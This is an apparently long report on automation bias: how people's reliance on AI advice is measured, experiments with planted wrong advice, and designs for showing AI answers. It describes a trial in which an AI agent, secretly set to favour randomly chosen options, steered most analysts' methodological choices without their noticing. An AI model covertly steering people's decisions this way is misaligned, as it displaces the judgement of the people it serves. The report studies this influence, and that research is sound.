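weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a builder first estimates that a repair will cost 100 dollars, sees an AI's estimate of 160 and settles on 145. The builder has moved 45 dollars across a gap of 60, so the weight on the advice is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it entirely. A negative weight means moving away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means going past it.

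The formula doesn't include the true answer, so researchers can use it when nobody knows that answer, but it cannot show whether people were right to change their estimates. If the repair costs 150 dollars, the AI's advice improved the builder's estimate, but if it costs 100 dollars, the builder's first estimate was correct and the advice made it worse.

Rosbach and colleagues mention the common benchmark that a person should move about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice. On average, people move about 30 percent of the way. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the average weight on the AI's advice was about 0.54, or just over halfway. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the AI's number pulled the doctors' estimates towards it. But moving halfway is only sensible when the adviser is about as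 accurate as the person, so if the AI was much more accurate than the doctors, they should have moved further.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 102 and ends at 105 gets a weight of 2.5 for a trivial change. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides people who moved away from the advice or past it.

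Another version of the formula divides the size of the person's move by that size plus the remaining distance to the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the builder had dropped from 100 to 80 dollars after seeing the AI's 160, the score would be 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.2, the same as for a builder who rose from 100 to 112.

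An average can also hide differences between people. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the AI's answer, or that half the group copied the AI and the other half ignored it. These groups need different remedies, so the individual weights are worth looking at.

Rosbach and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a regression to estimate how much the experts' first estimates and the AI's estimates each contributed to the experts' final ones. The experts' first estimates contributed slightly more than the AI's.

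### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct test of over-reliance is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Skitka did this with conflicting directives, and medical researchers later did it with scans. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. In a later trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy, but only a comparison with untrained physicians could show whether the training had helped.

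Sánchez considers this evidence preliminary because it comes from single or limited studies. The review also describes a trial with the opposite problem. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases, not significantly better than the 74 percent scored by physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access evidently gained little from a tool that could have helped them a great deal, whether because they distrusted its answers or didn't ask it the right questions.

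Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a larger test with chatbots, using 1,372 participants across three experiments. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

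Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Those with access consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

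If those two effects stayed the same at any error rate, the chatbot would have improved average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Following it as readily as the participants did would therefore have helped them with most real chatbots.

Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. The results fit that description, but accuracy doesn't measure how much people scrutinised the answer. Someone who thought hard about the puzzle and then trusted the chatbot would have produced the same pattern as someone who copied its answer at once.

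### When people stop saying "I don't know"

All these measures compare one answer with another, so they miss cases where AI leads people to answer questions they would otherwise have left alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured this effect in 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI they used got them wrong almost every time.

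The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, each right answer earned 10 cents, each wrong answer cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rate their confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% |
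| 2: the same, with money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 3: the same, with frequent reminders of the money at stake | | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |
| 4: the same, with money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large in every row, and it doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for help. In the second experiment without money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

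Having money at stake made people more careful. In the second experiment, people requested advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and the share of correct answers with AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. That was about half the rate of people who had money at stake and no AI. Under these rules, answering pays only when a person is more than 50 percent likely to be right, so most people in both groups would have done better to decline more often.

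Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain their results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants may not have known that. When the researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, the models often answered all but the hardest one correctly, so someone used to such a model had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments do establish that making an answer available nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses, even when that is the best response.

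An organisation can easily measure this effect by adding "not enough evidence to decide" to its decision form and comparing how often people choose it with and without AI advice. If people almost stop choosing it when they have AI advice, the organisation should check whether the cases have really become clearer.

### What predicts deference

Experience usually makes people rely on AI less. Rosbach and colleagues found this among the pathologists, and experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI less. They cite an earlier study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a system disagreed. But relying less isn't always an improvement, as the professional forecasters in Logg's experiments showed.

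Kahn and colleagues measured both too much and too little trust in advice. They surveyed 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a target in a hypothetical military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust came closer to what the advice deserved. The researchers had considered that cadets might over-rely on algorithms because modern warfare rewards speed.

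Military training is one possible explanation, since all cadets learn about AI and decision-making. However, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

The military has good reason to care about both kinds of error. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

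In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people deferred to AI more if they trusted it more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning ability. The trust result matches the annotation experiment described earlier, though Skitka's students followed their aid even though they underrated it.

Confidence is a poor guide to how far people defer because it means different things before and during AI use. Pathologists who were confident before they saw the AI's estimate relied on it less, but those who were confident while using it relied on it more. The estimate may have caused that later confidence, as the AI's answers did in the film and puzzle experiments. A reviewer's confidence after reading the AI's advice is therefore not evidence of independent judgement.

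Experiments have disagreed about whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure, perhaps because haste makes advice harder to check but can also leave no time to read it. Rosbach and colleagues later found that pathologists relied more on the AI when they were hurried. The pathologists did not switch from correct answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did switch, their errors were larger. Shaw and Nave found that people followed a chatbot's right and wrong answers even under time pressure, and that the right answers offset some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying.

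Financial incentives help only partly. In the film experiments, money reduced requests for advice and improved accuracy, but it did not bring "I don't know" answers back to their usual level. When Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told participants after each question whether they were right, people did better overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. The payments were small and participants had little reason to care about the tasks, so the results may not carry over to a surgeon or a judge, who has much more to lose from an error.

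### Measuring deference without a right answer

Most of these tests need a known answer, and judgement calls don't have one. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show that people deferred to it, because they may have reached the same view independently.

One solution is to choose by coin flip which of two defensible options the AI recommends. The people who hear one recommendation will then, on average, resemble those who hear the other, so any difference in what the two groups choose, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the AI.

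Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026. Two of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the third took part in its fellowship programme. They recruited analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Fifty of these analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, which used the model Claude Opus 4.8.

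Their task was to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. As Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, this involved four analytical choices before the recommendation itself:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare the farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much productivity changed over time
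- whether to assess the programme's effect on all the cooperative's farms or only on those enrolled in it
- whether to give each farm equal weight or give more weight to farms that produce more

Both options are reasonable in each case. For example, looking only at enrolled farms shows what the programme did for those who joined, while looking at the whole membership may be more relevant to a decision about expansion. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The researchers called this its lean. The agent argued for that option but was told not to distort the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the leans.

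### What the coin flips revealed

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time across the four analytical choices. They agreed with it most often on how to measure productivity (92 percent) and how to weight the farms (90 percent), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report. Agreement was 82 percent on the comparison method and 81 percent on which farms to include.

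The 86 percent overstates how many choices the agent determined, because analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched its random lean about half the time. The difference between the groups is a better measure. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its lean determined about 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless. Half of those, or 14 percent of all choices, matched the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86 percent.

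Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report on the trial, gives results for analysts who had expressed a preference before the agent made its case. When the agent favoured the other option, 60 percent of them switched, compared with 6 percent when it favoured the option they already preferred. The 6 percent is a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds for unrelated reasons. The coin flip determined which analysts met with disagreement, so the gap cannot arise because the agent disagreed mainly with people who had weak reasons.

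The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured discontinuation. The main statistical model estimated an effect of 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7 percent of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, notes that a simpler analysis gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both tests covered only an effect in the expected direction. Testing for either direction would roughly double both p-values. The true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 40 points.

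Obozrevatel reports the researchers' explanation that analysts had less room for judgement when they made a recommendation, because by then they had an estimate of how much the programme raised productivity and a threshold for whether it was worthwhile. But the earlier choices had helped produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the agent's leans were correct for 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

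The agent may therefore have influenced the result mainly through choices that looked technical. This result is exploratory and comes from very few people, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. There was also weak evidence (an effect of 23 points, p = 0.110) that the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate.

### What the analysts reported afterwards

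After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

These two figures don't show that the analysts were hiding anything. Someone who has to justify a method normally gives reasons for it without saying where they heard them. Some of the agent's arguments were probably standard, and an analyst would have given them anyway, though near-verbatim copies are harder to explain that way.

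Comparing analysts' ratings with their choices gives stronger evidence that they misjudged the agent's influence. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it did those who credited the agent. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

Asking people how much they relied on an AI is therefore a poor way to find out, and so is reading their written reasons. A manager reading one of these reports would have seen a competent analyst giving sound arguments, with no sign that a coin flip had determined which arguments the analyst made.

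### Is it a mistake to be persuaded?

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. This is a good objection, because both options were defensible and no analyst was wrong to choose either. Someone without a settled view on how to weight farms may reasonably accept a colleague's suggestion. The trial also had no group with human advisers, so it can't show whether an AI is more persuasive than a person. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

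The result still matters despite this objection. If the opposite coin flip would have persuaded most analysts to choose the other option, their choices depended more on which case they heard than on a comparison of the two. An analyst who has weighed both options should be able to give the best argument for the one they rejected. An organisation that hires experts for their judgement also has reason to want that judgement to affect the outcome, even when any outcome would be defensible.

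The consequences are greater when many people use the same model. If ten teams make such choices independently, their results will differ, and readers can see how much the results depend on the method. If all ten follow the same AI, their results may agree only because they made the same choices.

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports two limits Anthropic acknowledges on how far the trial's numbers apply elsewhere. The trial covered only one task, and the researchers had set the agents to favour an option. Obozrevatel adds that the researchers made this preference deliberately strong to measure the effect. An ordinary agent might present both options evenly or have no preference, and would then probably have less influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only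 after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives weaker protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data, though an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on such choices.

The trial does not show that the analysts would have been better off without the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Even an assistant that prevents technical mistakes can still make too many of the judgement calls.

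### Running the test in an organisation

An organisation can use the same method in a training exercise. Suppose a hospital gives 40 managers a realistic exercise about choosing between the scanner and the nurses. A coin flip decides which option each manager's AI argues for. If the scanner is chosen by 70 percent of the managers whose AI argues for it and 40 percent of those whose AI argues for the nurses, the effect is 30 percentage points and the agreement rate is 65 percent.

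With only 20 managers in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 60 points. Having each person make several decisions, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, makes the estimate more precise without recruiting more people. The managers should be told about the coin flips afterwards. Secretly biasing the advice on a real grant would be much harder to justify.

For real decisions, members can record their preferences before they see the AI's recommendation, and the organisation can compare how often they switch when the AI agrees with them and when it disagrees. This is weaker evidence than randomising which way the AI leans, because the AI may disagree mostly with people who have overlooked something and would be right to switch. It still reveals more than the final vote, and it takes each member only a minute or two.

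It also helps to find out which choices affect the conclusion. Turner recommends being able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. If the farming analysis favours expansion under both ways of weighting the farms, the agent's influence on that choice matters little. If the recommendation reverses, the analyst should report both results, so that whoever decides about the programme knows the answer depends on a judgement call.

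## Choosing when and how the AI's answer is shown

The same AI advice can help or mislead people, depending on when they see it and what comes with it. An organisation has to choose whether to show the advice before or after people judge the case, whether to include an explanation or a confidence figure, and whether to present arguments for one option or several.

### Before, after or on request

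People who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it and adjust too little. A radiologist who sees an AI's box around a shadow looks at that shadow as a possible tumour, and may search the rest of the scan less carefully.

In their mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten AI suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of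 30 unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with and without it.

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from anchoring their initial judgement, and the record makes it possible to measure how much they defer to the AI afterwards. A milder option is to show the AI's advice only when people ask for it.

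Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both options as forms of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think by interrupting them at the moment of decision. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, give their own answer first and then reconsider, or wait 30 seconds for it.

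| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because participants also followed correct advice less often. Judging from the figures, accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

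The three forcing steps did about equally well, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between them. Participants found these designs more complex, and they tended to resist wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses an interface by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore pick the one in which they are most likely to follow wrong advice.

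Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others on the full task, which included choosing a replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making people ask for the AI's answer does little to limit its use when asking is easy. In the film experiments, participants who had to ask did so for most questions.

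*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) was a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors saw an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers. The doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the analysis and 82 percent afterwards. The 3-point difference between 85 and 82 percent could easily be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

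Anchoring can still be harmful despite this result. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so anchoring on its answer usually pulled people towards the right one, and the researchers did not plant wrong advice as Dratsch's team had. Showing the AI's answer first is reasonable when the AI is clearly better than the people using it and its errors are not especially dangerous.

The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently first, yet in 48 percent of a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when it had seen only the case. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore a poor check on it. The solution is to run the AI on the case alone and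 withhold its answer until the doctor has recorded theirs.

Anchoring may be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received an AI assessment before the consultation and others did not. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. But wrong assessments could have changed a few notes without making the groups distinguishable overall.

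### When explanations help

People will follow an AI's advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong, if they take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence or find the explanation plausible without checking it. An explanation may therefore fail to help them notice when the AI is wrong, even though a bad argument should reveal a bad answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), using AIs about as accurate as the participants. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Also highlighting the words that most influenced the AI did not improve accuracy, which was 88 percent. On beer reviews and on logic questions from a law school admission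 test, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

Explanations help more when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

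In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving such a maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, since tracing them takes almost as much work as finding the way. In another test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version followed the AI's wrong answers.

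In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible mistake. Real explanations often don't, and a language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw. The studies still suggest a useful test, which is to compare how long a person needs to check an answer with and without the explanation. If an AI answers a question about a lease by quoting the relevant clause and its page number, the reader can check the quotation in seconds, while a paragraph of legal reasoning may take as long to check as answering the question unaided. Checking the quotation still won't reveal a second clause that the AI left out.

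In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart of the AI's ethnic bias instead of an explanation of its answer. Forty-eight lay people decided whether to grant parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and the chart, in an order that varied between participants. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout. Adding the chart lowered agreement with the AI from 59 to 57 percent, which could be chance, and lowered the interface's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

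The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points without AI, 17 with it and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with it and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60 percent of the time about both groups would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

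Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem from the unequal numbers, but their results are so close to what chance would produce that they are weak evidence of greater fairness. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the charts showed random data, so the study can't show what accurate information about bias would do.

### Stated confidence and what people read into its absence

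People can use an AI's confidence figures to decide which answers most need checking. This works well only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The AI that Bansal and colleagues used for reviews was badly calibrated at first, and they corrected its figures before showing them to anyone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence improved people's performance, though some participants doubted the figures. When the AI asked questions meant to make people think, they became more engaged but trusted it less.

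People differ in how well they use information about how much to trust an AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on national security decisions, researchers described an AI to participants as deserving high or low confidence. The participants who had been most accurate in practice rounds changed their answers about 20 percent of the time for the high-confidence AI and 16 percent for the low-confidence one. The least accurate participants changed theirs at about the same rate for both, so the low-confidence description had little effect on the people who probably needed it most.

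A precise but wrong figure can mislead less experienced doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage. Some estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. Junior residents chose the correct next step in 77 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45 percent when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. Senior residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 91 and 89 percent.

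The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the wrong figures hurt decisions or how much the right ones helped. It also tested decisions based on written reports, not the reading of images. Still, the juniors' results are a reason to withhold risk percentages from trainees until they have made their own assessment.

People infer an AI's confidence even when it isn't shown. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to rate the confidence of people or AI systems they watched making decisions. Participants gave higher ratings when an answer came quickly or seemed easy to reach, even when the higher ratings weren't justified. A language model's speed depends more on the length of its answer and the load on its servers than on whether the answer is right. Fluent wording may have a similar effect,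 but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly in medicine.

Having an AI decline to answer when it is unsure may not solve this problem. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared systems that sometimes refused with one that always answered, and people did not see the refusing systems' definite answers as any more confident. If an organisation has set its AI to answer only above some confidence threshold, it should state that threshold and how often answers above it are right.

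### Making the case for more than one option

An AI can present the best evidence for each option instead of recommending one. This should weaken anchoring, because the reader has more than one starting point, and make it harder to overlook the evidence against the AI's preferred answer. Few studies have tested this directly, and the results so far are modest.

In a test by Bansal and colleagues, one version of the AI highlighted evidence for its two most likely answers. An "adaptive" version did this only when its confidence was low and otherwise explained just its first choice. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for each answer. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but neither version significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence figure alone. Doubting the AI's answer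 improves accuracy only if people can then find the right one. Participants were also less likely to rate explanations of two answers as useful.

These tasks all had right answers. The case for showing both sides seems stronger for judgement calls, where one answer may not be better than the other. In the farming trial, an agent that argued for one option determined most of the analysts' choices. No group had an agent that argued equally for both options, so the trial can't show whether that would have left more of the decision to the analysts.

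Two-sided advice also takes longer to read, and it can make a lopsided question look balanced. If 95 percent of similar cases turn out one way, two arguments of equal length will mislead people unless the AI also states the odds.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Most of these experiments use fixed cases and a single piece of advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), the advice changed as the doctor worked. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation.

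After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's answers in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62 percent without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57 percent with the assistant and 48 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from doctors keeping their own first choice and adding the assistant's suggestion lower on their list, which is a fairly safe way to use advice that may be wrong.

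To look for over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. When its leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who saw them gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for doctors who didn't. Without that comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like deference, though many of the doctors would probably have made the same mistake alone. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 37, and the study was too small to settle whether the difference was real (p = 0.09).

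The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy was about 8 points lower with it. This result is less reliable than it looks because the researchers classified a case as easy if the unassisted doctors in the same study had done well on it. If those doctors did well on some cases by luck, the assistant would look harmful on those cases.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the overall benefit. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using reference works, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Consultations also took 11 percent longer with the assistant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial with real patients in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions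 but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

### A worked choice for reading scans

Suppose a hospital is introducing an AI to help with the fracture scans from the earlier example, where the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent.

If a hospital decides to hide the AI's result until the doctor has read the scan, it also has to hide it in the list from which the doctor picks the next scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a study in which that list displayed the AI's "normal" label. Some radiologists read all the scans with that label in the AI-supported software and then switched to other software for the rest. Hiding the label keeps it from influencing the first reading, but the doctor can no longer go quickly through the scans that the AI labels normal. If the AI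 also moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, their position will still reveal its result, and the hospital may reasonably accept that to treat people sooner.

The doctor then records "fracture", "no fracture" or "unsure", and marks the place. The AI analyses the image without access to the doctor's answer. At five seconds a scan, recording the answer adds about eight minutes per 100 scans. It lets the hospital track every time a doctor changes their answer, but the doctor may be more inclined to defend a wrong first answer.

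Next, the software shows the AI's answer, and the doctor looks again only if it differs from their own. That happens on about 26 scans in 100, and at two minutes each, rechecking them takes 52 minutes. The hospital accepts that it won't catch the two scans that the doctor and the AI both got wrong, because finding them would mean rechecking all 74 scans on which they agreed.

For each disagreement, the AI marks the suspected fracture on the image instead of writing a paragraph about it, since a mark is quick to check. If the AI reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and the doctor has to re-examine the place they marked themselves. The hospital can also adjust how readily the AI reports a fracture. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* suggests a more sensitive setting for readers who seldom report borderline findings, though this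 also produces more false alarms.

The hospital adds a confidence figure only after checking it against its own past scans, separately for children and adults. An accurate figure helps the doctor decide when to defer to the AI, but it also makes the AI's rare confident errors harder to resist, especially for trainees. When confidence is low, the AI could show the evidence for both readings, but the hospital should test this on a sample first because the evidence that it helps is weak.

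The whole procedure takes about an hour per 100 scans. A doctor who overrides the AI on ten of those scans and is right on six adds two correct answers overall. Whether that is worth the hour depends on how serious the consequences of a missed fracture are. If most of the overrides turn out to be wrong, the hospital should let the AI's answer stand. It could show that answer first on most scans and have doctors record their own reading first on a random tenth, so that it would notice if the AI's accuracy declined.

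## Adding reviewers as a check on the AI

Adding a second reviewer works only if that person catches AI errors that the first reviewer misses. Two people who look at the same screen and trust the same system may miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is there.

### The two-person crew experiment

Skitka tested this remedy in the second study of the NASA report, using the same flight simulation as before. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in crews of two. Again, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

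In a two-person crew, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but was also given 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The study also tested two other remedies. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second learned that they must check them. A third group was given the same instruction as the second, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

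On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. A second person made no significant difference to either number, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. Training affected only the wrong directives:

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, plus training about the errors | 2.59 |

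The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Crews who had learned about the errors did significantly better than both other groups, though they still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. Their training may have failed to reduce omission errors because a directive on the screen can remind someone to check it, but there is no reminder when the aid doesn't announce an event.

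The second person may have helped even though the study found no significant difference. Results varied so much between crews that the study could easily have missed a reduction of half an error. But it would probably have detected the larger benefit of two independent checks. If each person missed 31 percent of the unannounced events (the average rate) and the two missed them independently, both would miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six events. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which reported the study, describes crews and individuals as equally likely to make both kinds of error, which goes slightly beyond the evidence.

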